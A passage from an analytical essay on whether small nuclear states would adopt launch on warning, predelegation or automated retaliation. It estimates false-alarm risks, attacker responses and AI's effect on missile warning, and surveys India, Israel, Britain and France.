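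The respondents were also in a different position from a government considering a disarming strike. They decided whether Britain should help an ally at the risk of one nuclear strike. A government considering a disarming strike would have military planners who had studied the target for years, and it might believe that waiting was more dangerous than attacking. If it learned of an automated system, it could add that system to its targets, an option the survey did not offer.

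Finally, the survey told people that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system. In a real crisis, an enemy would have no such assurance.

### Will the enemy believe it?

Deterrence depends on the enemy's estimate of r, while the actual value of r matters only once deterrence has failed. A small state that kept its system secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, would not change the enemy's estimate.

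Announcing an automated retaliation system only partly solves the problem of making the threat credible. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state is very unlikely to show its enemies the system's source code, because they might find a weakness in it. Leaders also dislike giving up control, so outsiders may doubt that anyone would hand the decision to a machine. And if automated threats bring an advantage, a state gains by claiming to have a system it has never built.

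They list several things that might persuade an enemy anyway: a public demonstration, a public statement the leader would be embarrassed to retract, private messages to the other side, or a reputation for distrusting one's own generals. Some of these are easier for a small state than others. Kim's record with rivals makes it easy to believe he would prefer a machine to an ambitious officer. A convincing demonstration would be harder, because a test launch looks much the same in foreign satellite data whether a person or a machine ordered it, as in the 1984 test of Perimeter.

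However, an automated system can deter an enemy that isn't certain it exists. If the enemy thinks there is one chance in four that a system exists and is switched on, its estimate of r rises from 0.3, the value for a state with no system, to 0.45, halfway to 0.6. With s at 0.92, the estimated chance of retaliation rises from 0.28 to 0.42. The small state gets a quarter of the deterrence that a system known to be real would bring, and if it has built nothing, it runs none of the risk of accidents. By this reasoning the cheapest policy is North Korea's published one, a vague law that nobody can check, whether or not there are orders to carry it out. If a defector or an intercepted message exposed the bluff, the policy would stop working and enemies would be less likely to believe later claims.

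States may also be able to look resolute without relying on machines. The University of Oxford's *Lauren Sukin publishes new article exploring who really shapes nuclear decision making* summarises experiments with American and British policy professionals and British MPs, and reports that public support for a nuclear threat makes it look more credible to outside observers. This could help an elected government in Delhi or Jerusalem, but it would be less useful to a ruler whose public cannot disagree with him. Public support also shows only that a state is willing to retaliate, so it will not deter an enemy who expects to kill the leader and destroy the launchers.

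### How an attacker might respond

The table's best case for the small state is automated retaliation against an attacker who destroys each weapon with a probability of 0.95. The chance of retaliation is then 0.83, but an attacker who believes in the posture can reduce it in several ways.

The attacker can aim more weapons at each target. Suppose it finds 97 per cent of the launchers and each weapon has a 98 per cent chance of destroying its target. A second shot at every target almost eliminates the misses, but the launchers the attacker never found survive, so the chance of retaliation falls only to 0.71. Larger strikes work better against fixed sites such as bunkers and storage depots, whose positions the attacker already knows, but they also kill more people nearby.

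Missile defence does more to offset the gain from automation. If the attacker can fire two interceptors at every surviving missile, each with a 55 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one missile gets through falls to 0.36. With four interceptors per missile it falls to 0.09, below the 0.28 the state had before it built the automated system. Decoys would make the defence less effective. An attacker would want better defences anyway, but a rival's automated system makes them more urgent.

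A small state that activates its system only in a crisis gives its enemy a reason to attack the command system before the crisis becomes obvious, while the system is off and the warheads are still in storage. If the warheads were spread over ten sites, s would be 0.40, and with the system off and r at 0.3, the chance of retaliation would be only 0.12. An attacker that strikes this early can't claim to be answering an imminent threat, but its odds are several times better than they would be a week later.

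Cyberattacks may be the most tempting way to interfere with a nuclear command system, because they can start quietly. In war games that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran with an international mix of military officers, officials and academics, many players who could hack their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this ability went on to launch a nuclear attack, according to Schwartz and Horowitz's summary. Keeping a command system off the internet does not guarantee its safety, since the Stuxnet attack damaged Iranian nuclear equipment that was not connected to the internet. The United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities against Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026, as *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes, though neither country had nuclear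 weapons.

American strategists use "left of launch" to mean everything an attacker can do to an enemy's missiles before they take off. An article in The New Republic describes militaries building AI into the systems that predict a launch and the weapons that could prevent one. An automated retaliation system that relies on sensors and radio links gives an attacker more to sabotage. But a dead link to the leadership is one of Perimeter's conditions for firing, so a partly successful cyberattack on a similar system could help bring about the retaliation it was supposed to prevent. That risk may deter an attacker who understands it, but it will not deter one who does not know the system exists.

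Automation also weakens an attacker's incentive for restraint. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses Perimeter as an example of a commitment that leaves little chance to override or de-escalate once something has triggered it. An attacker has a reason to spare cities if it can threaten them to stop a leader from firing his last weapons, but not if those weapons will fire whatever it does. An attacker that was certain of retaliation and struck anyway might as well hit everything at once, including the cities where surviving officials would be trying to regain control.

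## How much do they raise the risk of accidental or mistaken use?

Launch on warning, predelegation and automated retaliation each remove a safeguard against mistakes, so each has its own typical way of going wrong.

| Posture | Typical failure | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | A leader fires on a false alarm | Another kind of sensor, a few more minutes, or an officer who doubts the alarm |
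| Predelegation | A commander fires without permission, or wrongly concludes that the conditions hold | A rule that several people must act together, or restored contact with the capital |
| Automated retaliation | Sensors report an attack that has not happened, through a fault or because somebody deceived them | A crew that refuses, or a system that stays off in peacetime |

The evidence is best for launch on warning, because the United States and the Soviet Union ran warning systems for decades and some of their errors became public.

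### False alarms and one real missile

*False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's 2016 paper for RAND, gives the causes of four well-known false alarms. In one, on 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack because somebody had loaded a training tape into the live system. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes.

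On 3 June 1980, American screens again showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. The number displayed kept changing without any pattern, and the sensors had detected no missiles. A faulty computer chip in the communications equipment had produced the false figures, and it did so again three days later.

In both cases the sensors were working, and the error arose between them and the screens. Barrett points out that requiring satellites and radar to agree does not prevent such errors. Officers caught these errors because they could check the original readings. Some Chinese engineers favour giving officers only a single merged verdict, which would make that check harder.

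On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook reflected sunlight for the launch of an American missile, and then of four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch. His reasoning was sound for the Soviet Union, which had well over a thousand missile launchers that an attacker would have needed to destroy. An officer in Pyongyang or Islamabad could not rely on it, because five missiles might be enough to kill the leaders and hit the main storage sites.

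On 25 January 1995 Russian radar detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch, but the message had not reached the radar crews. The alert reached President Yeltsin, who activated his nuclear briefcase. After a few minutes the radars showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Barrett reports that a single rocket apparently got so much attention because Russian officers feared a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which could disable electronics across a wide area. A small number of missiles, which had reassured Petrov in 1983, was therefore part of what alarmed the Russians in 1995.

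Both men also had a little time. Yeltsin could watch the rocket's path for several minutes, and relations with the United States were good. A leader whose enemy is 200 km away would have to decide before the path became clear.

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a real missile from its north into Pakistan. The unarmed cruise missile, which outside experts identified as a BrahMos, flew about 124 km past the border and crashed near Mian Channu after less than four minutes over Pakistan. Two days later India blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, and it later dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. Pakistan's air force had tracked the missile, and Pakistan protested but did not fire back.

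A second sensor would not have helped in this case, since any working sensor would have correctly detected a missile. The outcome depended on how Pakistan interpreted it. Pakistan had reason to assume a mistake because the two countries were not in a crisis and only one missile had arrived, with no explosion. If the same accident had happened in May 2025, while India was striking Pakistani air bases, Pakistani officers would have had much less reason to do so.

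### How likely is an alarm to be real?

We can calculate how a crisis changes the probability that an alarm is real. Let h be the chance that an attack begins in a given hour, d the chance that the sensors report an attack if one begins, and f the chance of a false alarm in an hour without an attack. The probability that an alarm is real is then hd / (hd + (1 − h)f).

Public data suggest a rough value for f. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) reports between 43 and 255 low-level alarms a year in the American system from 1977 to 1983. Each year also had either zero or two alarms serious enough for officers to hold a "threat assessment conference". There were six of these serious alarms in the seven years, or about one in every 10,000 hours.

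The table below uses that rate and assumes that the sensors catch 99 per cent of real attacks. The next column adds an independent second sensor that also catches 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100. The last column keeps a single sensor but makes false alarms ten times as frequent, as they might be in a crisis with many exercises, jamming and troop movements.

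| Chance that an attack begins this hour | One sensor | Two independent sensors | One sensor, ten times the false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 49% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 91% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 99% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99.9% | 50% |

A one-in-a-million chance of attack each hour adds up to a little under 1 per cent a year. That is already a dangerous level for peacetime, but an alarm would still almost certainly be false. If the hourly chance is one in 1,000, or about 15 per cent over a week, the same alarm from the same equipment is probably real.

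Leaders have to estimate h, and frightened people tend to overestimate danger. Suppose the true chance is one in 100,000 and a leader in a crisis believes it is one in 1,000. Even if he reasons correctly and his sensors work as well as ever, he will think an alarm is 91 per cent likely to be real when the right figure is 9 per cent.

American procedures made this worse. In a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote, Blair explained that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, meaning the general assessment of whether an attack was likely. Positive readings from any two were enough for a high-confidence warning, so in a crisis, political tension and a single faulty sensor could together produce one. A leader who heard that the warning was "high confidence" might then add his own fear of attack to it, counting the crisis twice.

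NORAD also worried that saboteurs might cause an unexplained sensor failure, and in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat one as a sign of attack. Barrett imagines a similar case in which a Russian satellite detects flares near American missile fields, and debris destroys it before it can send anything more. Russian officers then have to decide whether the loss was an accident or the start of a war. A small state with two or three satellites would face this problem more often than one with dozens.

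### Estimates for the United States and Russia

Barrett and colleagues used this history to estimate the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch because of a false alarm. They define inadvertent nuclear war as a war that one side starts because it wrongly believes it is under attack. SIPRI uses "inadvertent" differently, for escalation in which a state's actions provoke the other side more than the state expected.

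The estimate uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to combine to cause a disaster. In calm times, staff would have to treat a serious false alarm as credible enough to take to the leader, and the leader would have to choose to fire. In a crisis, a low-level alarm that nobody can explain before time runs out also counts as serious. The model uses once in 50 years as the most likely rate of crises like the one over Cuba in 1962, and a length of 13 to 30 days for each. A computer ran 10,000 trials with values drawn from the plausible ranges.

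| Yearly chance of launch on a false alarm | If leaders might believe an alarm at any time | If they would believe one only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% interval | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

The ranges are more informative than the averages. In the first column, the top of the interval is 350 times the bottom, and Barrett and colleagues advise giving little weight to any single figure.

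The model's weakest input is the probability that a leader would fire on a false alarm. No leader has ever done so, and the paper identifies only one case, in 1995, in which a leader explicitly considered it. To estimate the chance of something that has never happened, the model starts by treating every probability as equally likely and then updates on the cases observed. After one case without a launch, this gives an average chance of one in three that the next leader would fire, which is probably much too high. The model also leaves out many ways a warning system could fail, which lowers its estimate of the risk. The alarm counts were 30 years old when the paper appeared, and the model assumes that Russian systems behave like American ones.

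The absence of such a war is a poor check on the estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without one rule out only a yearly chance above about 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the true chance were 2 per cent a year, there would still have been a 47 per cent chance of no such war in that time. Martin Hellman, an American engineer, separately estimated that deterrence between the two countries fails at a rate of about 1 per cent a year from all causes. His figure is similar, but the Barrett model uses his frequency of crises, so the two estimates are not independent.

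Warning time has a large effect on the results. The median falls from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year if both countries lengthen the warning by credibly keeping their missile submarines far from each other's coasts. The model assumes that the time needed to explain a low-level alarm follows an exponential distribution. If the average is m minutes and the leader has t minutes, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is e^(−t/m).

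That formula can be used to compare a large state with a small one. Suppose an alarm takes two minutes to explain on average, and alarms come as often as they did in America, at about 143 a year, or five or six in a two-week crisis. A leader with 19 minutes to decide, about the time available against an intercontinental missile, would have roughly a one-in-2,400 chance of reaching the deadline with an alarm still unexplained. A leader with four minutes, as India might have against a Chinese missile, would have about an even chance. The two-minute average is an assumption, and Barrett and colleagues say they chose the distribution for mathematical reasons and not from data, but a shorter deadline would raise the risk steeply under most assumptions.

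Small nuclear states may also have more crises. India and Pakistan had serious ones in 1999, 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025, about one every five years since their 1998 tests. In the American and Russian model, crises occur on average once every 37 years. If calm periods are safe, the estimated risk rises roughly in proportion to the frequency of crises, so the mean of 1 per cent a year would become about 8 per cent. This is a crude calculation for two countries that have not adopted launch on warning, but it suggests how dangerous it would be for them to copy the superpowers' procedures.

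### Commanders who have to judge for themselves

Under predelegation, a commander rather than the leader has to judge whether uncertain evidence justifies firing. Part of that evidence is lost communications, which often have an innocent cause. Barrett and colleagues note that on 23 October 2010 the United States lost contact with 50 of its nuclear missiles for 45 minutes. There was no attack, and the missile crews had no authority to fire on their own. In a predelegated force, the loss of contact would have met one of the two usual conditions for firing.

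Something close to this happened in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, when American destroyers dropped practice charges to force up B-59, a Soviet submarine that had lost contact with Moscow. According to one man on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, an officer of equal rank, helped to calm him. Other Soviet veterans dispute parts of this account. If it is broadly right, the submarine was saved because another senior officer happened to be aboard.

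The risk from predelegation grows with the number of people who can fire. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder of authority has a one-in-1,000 chance of using it wrongly during a crisis, and that their errors are independent. With six holders, about as many as Eisenhower wanted, the chance that at least one fires wrongly is 0.6 per cent. With 126, one for each of Pakistan's land-based launchers, it is 12 per cent. A small state can limit this risk by giving authority to only a few generals, but it is then exposed to decapitation again.

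A rule that two officers must agree would greatly reduce mistaken launches if the officers erred independently, but officers in the same truck hear the same rumours, lose the same radio link and see the same explosions. Crews of different launchers probably do not err independently either, because a false report that the capital had been destroyed could reach all of them at once. A force might therefore go through many crises without incident and then fire a dozen missiles in a single one.

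### Machines that believe a false signal

An automated system like Perimeter would launch by mistake only if several things went wrong together. Suppose its sensors falsely report a nuclear explosion once in ten years, and its link to the leadership is down for one hour in 1,000. If these failures are unrelated, they will coincide about once in 10,000 years. But if whatever fools the sensors also cuts the link half the time, as an earthquake or a heavy bombardment might, they will coincide about once in 20 years. Testing each part separately would not show whether the failures are related.

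Perimeter's off switch limits this risk to crises, but that is when bombing, jamming and power failures are most likely. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), summarising Barrett's paper, recommends that the United States do what it can to reduce the probability that Russia will activate the system. This is also good advice for any other state whose enemy has such a system.

False signals can also be deliberate, and NTI warned that a cyberattack could send them to commanders. A state has little reason to trick an enemy into firing at it, but a terrorist group or a third country might want to provoke a launch. Barrett and colleagues estimate that nuclear terrorism causes far fewer serious false warnings than ordinary faults do, though they assume that terrorists would not time an attack to coincide with a crisis.

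Hackers can cause trouble without faking an attack. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, considers attacks that undermine trust in data the most dangerous for escalation. She also argues that concentrating command in a few central nodes makes a network more efficient but can give states a reason to escalate deliberately. A small state that depends on one bunker and one set of sensors would have such a network.

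### What players did when they could hack the other side

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, tested some of these fears in a war game with 580 players. The players formed 115 groups, each acting as the leaders of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis. Some groups had an exploit, a way of hacking the enemy's nuclear command system. Some learned that their own system was vulnerable, and others were in both situations or neither.

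In the opening scenario, about a third of the groups put their nuclear forces on alert, but none used nuclear weapons. In a different scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with an exploit launched nuclear attacks. Schneider and colleagues conclude that confidence is a greater danger than fear. Players who feared for their own command system did not rush to fire first, but those who believed they could disable the enemy's were drawn to more aggressive counterforce attacks.

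Fear made groups with vulnerable command systems more inclined to predelegate authority or automate their response, a slower effect that matters more for small nuclear states. The game suggests that one side's hacking could push the other into the postures where accidents are most likely, even if nobody fires during the crisis.

About half of the groups had an exploit, so the percentages are based on at most a dozen or so groups. The players risked nothing, and they knew that the exploit would work as described, which no real leader would know. The comparison between groups is more reliable than the frequency of nuclear use, because all the groups played under the same artificial conditions.

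### Would AI cut false alarms?

AI could reduce mistakes by recognising a launch sooner and leaving more time to check it. In the four-minute example above, two extra minutes would cut the chance that an alarm is still unexplained at the deadline from about one in two to one in four. Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that faster analysis could give a leader time to reason instead of reacting, and that tired or badly trained people make errors that software would not. He also expects armed forces to test such systems strictly, since they want their weapons to work and dislike giving up control.

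The same article explains why the gain may not appear. Software can learn from recorded launches what one rocket looks like, but not what an attack designed to evade detection looks like, so engineers would have to simulate that. Opponents could also feed the system misleading signals. And if commanders trusted the system completely, they might remove the officers whose job is to question its output.

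Officers who remain part of the launch decision may stop doubting the automated system. Horowitz cites experiments in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft after trusting a system that had misidentified the planes.

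Whether AI reduces the risk on balance depends on how many false alarms occur and what share of them people catch. Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm a year, and officers catch 99 in 100. On average, one gets through every 100 years. If AI cuts false alarms to one every ten years, but officers come to trust it and catch only half, one gets through every 20 years, five times as often. In this example, AI lowers the risk only if officers catch more than 90 per cent of the remaining false alarms.

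People are right to find a rare alarm more convincing than a frequent one. If the chance of attack in a given hour is one in 10,000, making false alarms ten times rarer would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent. But this holds only if the software works as well in a crisis as it did in tests. Petrov did not fully trust the new system he was using, and his distrust was useful. Horowitz suggests that a little excess doubt might be a sensible hedge in missile warning, though too much would waste the benefits.

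AI outside the warning system can cause the same error by changing what a leader expects. Shanahan worries about faked audio or video of an enemy leader, and about flawed analysis that passes from one system to another until nobody knows that AI produced it. In the formula, such material raises h without affecting the sensors. A convincing fake of an enemy leader threatening war could make the next ordinary false alarm look like a real attack.

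Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, concludes that more AI does not currently mean more stability, because the scenarios in which AI helps depend on transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust. Her argument is conceptual and concentrates on Russia. Her conclusion is also too broad for missile warning, since a state can make its own sensors more accurate without its enemy's trust. The narrower worry about officers' trust in the machine has better evidence, though it comes from laboratories and aircraft identification. No published study has measured how nuclear warning officers behave with an AI system.

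### When is the added risk worth taking?

A government that adopts one of these postures accepts a higher risk of mistaken nuclear use in return for a lower risk of a disarming attack. Let D be the yearly chance of a deliberate disarming attack without the posture, c the fraction of D that the posture removes, and M the yearly chance of mistaken nuclear use that it adds. If the two disasters are equally bad, the posture is worth having only if M is less than c × D.

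| Yearly chance of attack without the posture | Highest tolerable added risk if the posture removes a tenth of it | If it removes half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 2,000 years |
| 1% | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 200 years |
| 5% | Once in 200 years | Once in 40 years |

Barrett and colleagues' mean estimate of 2 per cent a year covers launches by either country, so each country's share is about 1 per cent. If launch on warning added that much risk to a small state and halved the chance of an attack, it would be worth having only if the chance of an attack without it was above 2 per cent a year. At the bottom of the published range, that threshold falls to 0.02 per cent. The evidence is too weak to settle which figure is right, but a government can use this calculation to see what it would have to believe to justify launch on warning.

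A mistaken nuclear launch would probably bring nuclear retaliation on the small state's cities, while a disarming strike with conventional weapons might destroy its arsenal but leave most of its people alive. If its government considers mistaken war ten times worse than a disarming strike, every tolerable risk in the table must be divided by ten. The share c is also easy to overestimate, since predelegation and automation change an attacker's mind only in intermediate cases.

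A country can reduce the risk of mistaken launch by lowering its alert only in calm periods, when a deliberate attack is least likely. About half of the risk in Barrett and colleagues' main estimate arises in these periods. They found that if one country lowered its alert half of the time, the total risk fell by about a quarter, and if both did, it fell by half. Pavel Podvig, who proposed the idea, wanted the changes to be secret so that an attacker would always have to assume a full alert. The published model leaves out the effect on deliberate war, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute cautions that somebody would have to study that effect first.

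### Two forces on alert

The rule also assumes that D stays constant when a state changes its posture, but D may change if a rival reacts. Suppose India and Pakistan both adopt launch on warning, neither intends to attack, and each puts the chance of attack by the other at one in 100,000 per hour. Each would judge a single-sensor alarm to be about 9 per cent likely to be real. Pakistan then loads warheads onto its missiles to protect them. Indian officers cannot tell whether Pakistan did this to protect them or to prepare an attack, and raise their estimate to one in 10,000. An alarm from the same sensor in Delhi now seems 50 per cent likely to be real. India raises its own alert in response, Pakistan revises its estimate to one in 1,000, and an alarm from the same sensor in Islamabad seems 91 per cent likely to be real.

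One side may not know that a crisis is under way. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed a nuclear release in an exercise called Able Archer. Barrett says Soviet leaders temporarily mistook it for cover for a real strike, although historians dispute how seriously they took the idea. He calls this a one-sided crisis. Western officials did not think they were in a crisis, so they had no reason to be careful with their own alerts.

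Each state's mistakes also endanger the other. Suppose two rival states can each adopt a posture that cuts the yearly chance of a deliberate attack on itself by 0.3 percentage points but adds a 0.2-point chance that it starts a war by mistake. Looking only at its own posture, each government sees a net gain of 0.1 points and adopts it. But a mistaken launch by either country is a disaster for both, so each now faces 0.4 points more risk of accidental war in exchange for 0.3 points less risk of deliberate attack. Both are worse off than if neither had adopted the posture, yet neither would gain by giving it up alone.

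## Which small states would adopt them, and what else could they do?

Besides shortening its reaction time, a government that fears a disarming strike can hide its weapons better, build more of them or rely on a stronger ally. Its choice depends on its neighbours, its money and how much its leaders trust their officers.

### Narang's theory of nuclear choices

In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), the political scientist Vipin Narang tried to explain why nuclear states other than the two superpowers manage their weapons so differently, and he identified three strategies. A state with a catalytic strategy threatens to reveal or use a nuclear weapon so that a patron, usually the United States, will step in to end the crisis. A state with an assured retaliation strategy threatens to answer a nuclear attack in kind. A state with an asymmetric escalation strategy threatens to use nuclear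 weapons first if an enemy attacks it with conventional forces.

McAllister, Coe and colleagues (2015), in *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17*, an exchange between Narang and his reviewers, describe how the theory works. It asks up to four questions in order:

1. Does the state have a patron that would probably intervene? If so, it chooses the catalytic strategy, which is cheap.
2. If not, does a nearby enemy with stronger conventional forces threaten its existence? If so, it chooses asymmetric escalation.
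3. If not, do its leaders distrust the armed forces? If so, they choose assured retaliation, which lets them keep tight control of the weapons.
4. If they trust the armed forces, can they afford asymmetric escalation? If so, they choose it, and otherwise they settle for assured retaliation.

In a review of the book, Alexandre Debs counted its theory as right in eight of nine cases, the exception being Israel since 1991. The cases come from six countries, three of which count twice because they changed strategy in the early 1990s. The book leaves out North Korea. It also leaves out Britain, on the grounds that Britain gave up an independent deterrent when it placed its forces under NATO's effective control in 1958.

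Debs and another reviewer, Andrew Coe, thought the first two questions explained nearly everything. In their simpler version, a state without a patron chooses assured retaliation if it is conventionally strong and asymmetric escalation if it is weak. Narang replied that this version correctly predicts India's and China's choices, but for the wrong reason. Both countries keep to assured retaliation because their leaders insist on controlling the weapons, so either could change its strategy if its leaders came to trust their officers more, even if its enemies stayed the same.

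None of the four questions concerns a threat to the arsenal itself. If the state capable of a disarming strike is a stronger neighbour, as India is for Pakistan, the theory already predicts asymmetric escalation, which pushes a state to let its crews fire early in a war. If the attacker is far away, the theory predicts no change of strategy, but assured retaliation stops working unless the state protects its weapons or fires them sooner. The third question suggests how it would fire them sooner. Leaders who distrust their officers should prefer launch on warning, because it leaves the decision with the leaders, while those who trust their officers can predelegate. China fits this extension of the theory, since it has kept central control while building the sensors for launch on warning, but it is only one case and has far more money than the six small states.

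Narang later distinguished two kinds of state that give crews the ability to fire in peacetime. Some, like Britain, are confident in their procedures. Others are so afraid of losing contact with their forces that they accept the risk of unauthorised use every day. He thought no state was in the second group in 2019, though Pakistan may have been briefly after its 1998 tests. A government that suddenly learned its rival could find its launchers might join that group.

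Vulnerability alone has rarely led states to adopt these postures. Christopher Clary calculates in *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), edited by Narang and Sagan, that the median nuclear state took 16 years after its first working device to field a mobile or well-protected launcher. In 1969 the Soviet Union had perhaps 200 warheads for every Chinese one, and its officials sounded out other governments about striking China's nuclear sites, but it did not attack them. India had no launcher that could survive an attack for about two decades after its 1974 test, and it kept its weapons disassembled. However, these states mostly lacked the means to launch on warning, so their history shows only that they could live with vulnerability.

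### Britain and France

Britain and France have no land-based missiles to launch on warning, and each keeps at least one missile submarine at sea. In both countries an enemy could kill the leaders more easily than it could find the weapons.

Britain's letters of last resort already tell submarine captains what to do if the government is destroyed, so Britain would gain little from automated retaliation. That would change if an enemy learned to follow the patrolling submarine. Britain would then have to get a second boat to sea, which it could probably do for a few weeks with its fleet of four. If it could not, the government might tell captains to be ready to fire within minutes, or to treat an attack on the submarine as grounds for launching. Either order would take away the captains' time to check what has happened, which is what makes the present arrangement tolerable.

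France relies on succession. Under Article 7 of its constitution, the president of the Senate takes over if the president dies, or the government if the Senate president cannot act. All of them normally work in Paris, within a few kilometres of each other. France has published nothing like the British letters, although it may have secret orders. Narang thinks French submarine crews probably have the physical ability to fire, so a written order would be enough to predelegate launch authority. This would cost almost nothing and need no new equipment, which makes it the most likely French response to a growing threat of decapitation.

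France also has nuclear missiles on aircraft, which it could use for a single warning strike before any larger attack. Narang counts this as asymmetric escalation. The aircraft are much easier to destroy than the submarines, but France can lose every aircraft and still retaliate.

### India

India has no patron, is stronger than Pakistan and has politicians who distrust military control of nuclear weapons, so the theory correctly predicts its posture of assured retaliation. In its 2003 doctrine, India promises not to use nuclear weapons first but reserves the right to answer a major chemical or biological attack with them.

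Launch on warning is useless to India against Pakistan because missile flights are too short, and against China it would give India a few minutes at best. Predelegation would break with decades of civilian control. India is more likely to keep more missiles ready to fire, with warheads sealed in their canisters, while the prime minister's office holds the codes. Narang thinks India may keep control of its land-based missiles until late in a war but give submarine crews the ability to fire as soon as they go to sea.

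A conventional disarming strike would strain India's no-first-use promise more than a nuclear one would. If China destroyed Indian launchers with accurate conventional missiles, the promise, read literally, would forbid a nuclear reply. An Indian government that took this threat seriously would probably weaken the promise before it handed launch authority to officers or machines. In 2019 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that India had kept to no first use but that its future policy would depend on the circumstances.

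India may also become a state whose disarming strike others fear. Narang and Sagan write that Indian decision-makers have expressed interest in counterforce. If India wanted to destroy Pakistan's missiles before they left the ground, it would need its own missiles ready to launch within minutes, and that readiness would look much like preparation for launch on warning.

### Israel

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, a policy known as opacity. It reportedly has nuclear-armed cruise missiles on submarines, as well as land-based missiles and aircraft. No neighbour has nuclear weapons, so a disarming nuclear strike is unlikely for now.

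Scholars disagree about why Israel relies on assured retaliation. Narang says that Israel gave up its catalytic strategy because it felt abandoned by the United States after the 1991 Gulf War. Coe argues in McAllister and colleagues that after Iraq's defeat Israel could beat any neighbour with conventional forces, so threatening to use nuclear weapons first would only have invited chemical or biological retaliation. Coe's account fits better, because the United States has continued to arm and support Israel since then.

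Launch on warning would be especially dangerous for Israel. In June 2025 Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at it, all with conventional warheads. If Iran had owned even a few nuclear weapons, Israeli officers could not have told from radar which missiles carried them. Tehran is also only about 1,600 km from Tel Aviv, so a missile would arrive in roughly the time Israel would need to detect it and launch its own.

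Israel doesn't admit to having nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily threaten automated retaliation in public. It could still give secret orders to submarine captains, and it may have done so. An Iranian bomb would make such orders much more likely. Israel has preferred to respond to such threats by attacking its enemies' nuclear programmes, as it did in Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025.

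Israel could also turn to the United States for help again. During the 1973 war, according to Narang, defence minister Moshe Dayan ordered a check of nuclear delivery systems that he meant the United States to notice. Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, denied that this had pushed Washington into resupplying Israel. In 1991 the United States lent Israel Patriot missile defences. A patron can refuse to help, but it can also supply radars, interceptors and the threat of its own retaliation, all of which reduce the need to be ready to launch quickly.

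### Ways to survive without a hair trigger

A small state can protect its second strike in several ways that leave the leader time to think.

| Measure | Cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| More missile submarines | Very high; in 2015 Britain put four new boats at £31 billion, plus a £10 billion reserve | Boats in port and the radio link to those at sea |
| Dispersing launchers in a crisis | Little money, but armed missiles travel on public roads | Everything, if the attack comes first |
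| Decoys and spare shelters | Low | Stored warheads and the leaders |
| Hardening | Moderate | Any site that an accurate nuclear warhead can reach |
| A larger arsenal | Modest for warheads, high for launchers and crews | The command system |
| Communications that survive attack | Moderate to high, and hard to test | The weapons |
| Retaliation that can wait for days | The price of hidden weapons and working communications | Weapons that are not hidden |

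Better communications deserve more attention than they get, because they do the same job as predelegation without giving more officers the power to start a war. For the state with 50 weapons whose enemy can destroy each one with a probability of 0.99, predelegation raised the chance that a valid order gets through from 30 to 70 per cent, and so the chance of retaliation from 0.12 to 0.28. Backup radios, relay aircraft and spare command posts that got orders through equally often would raise the chance of retaliation by the same amount. Building 50 more weapons in separate places, without better communications, would raise it only to 0.19.

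Decoys could do more than any of these if the attacker is short of missiles. Suppose the same state adds 150 decoys that the attacker cannot tell from its 50 real launchers, and the attacker has 100 missiles. On average, half the real launchers are never shot at, and some almost certainly survive. The chance of retaliation then rises to 0.30, which is the chance that the order gets through. If the attacker has 200 missiles, it can fire at every object and the decoys no longer help.

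Clary's example of cheap decoys comes from 1999, when Serbia used the insides of milk cartons to imitate the radar signature of military equipment and sun-warmed containers of water to imitate its heat. NATO first claimed to have destroyed about 150 Serbian tanks and later cut the figure to 93. One former NATO staff officer thought the true number might be 12.

He also argues that ordinary traffic hides mobile launchers. A 2001 RAND study assumed that recognition software would correctly identify 80 per cent of moving launchers but would mistake 20 per cent of moving trucks and 5 per cent of moving cars for launchers. Pakistan had about 2.7 million cars and 500,000 trucks and buses in 2015. On RAND's assumptions about rural traffic, a search of the countryside would turn up ten of Pakistan's 126 land-based launchers and about 25,000 false targets. Most of the other launchers would be parked,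 so the search would miss them.

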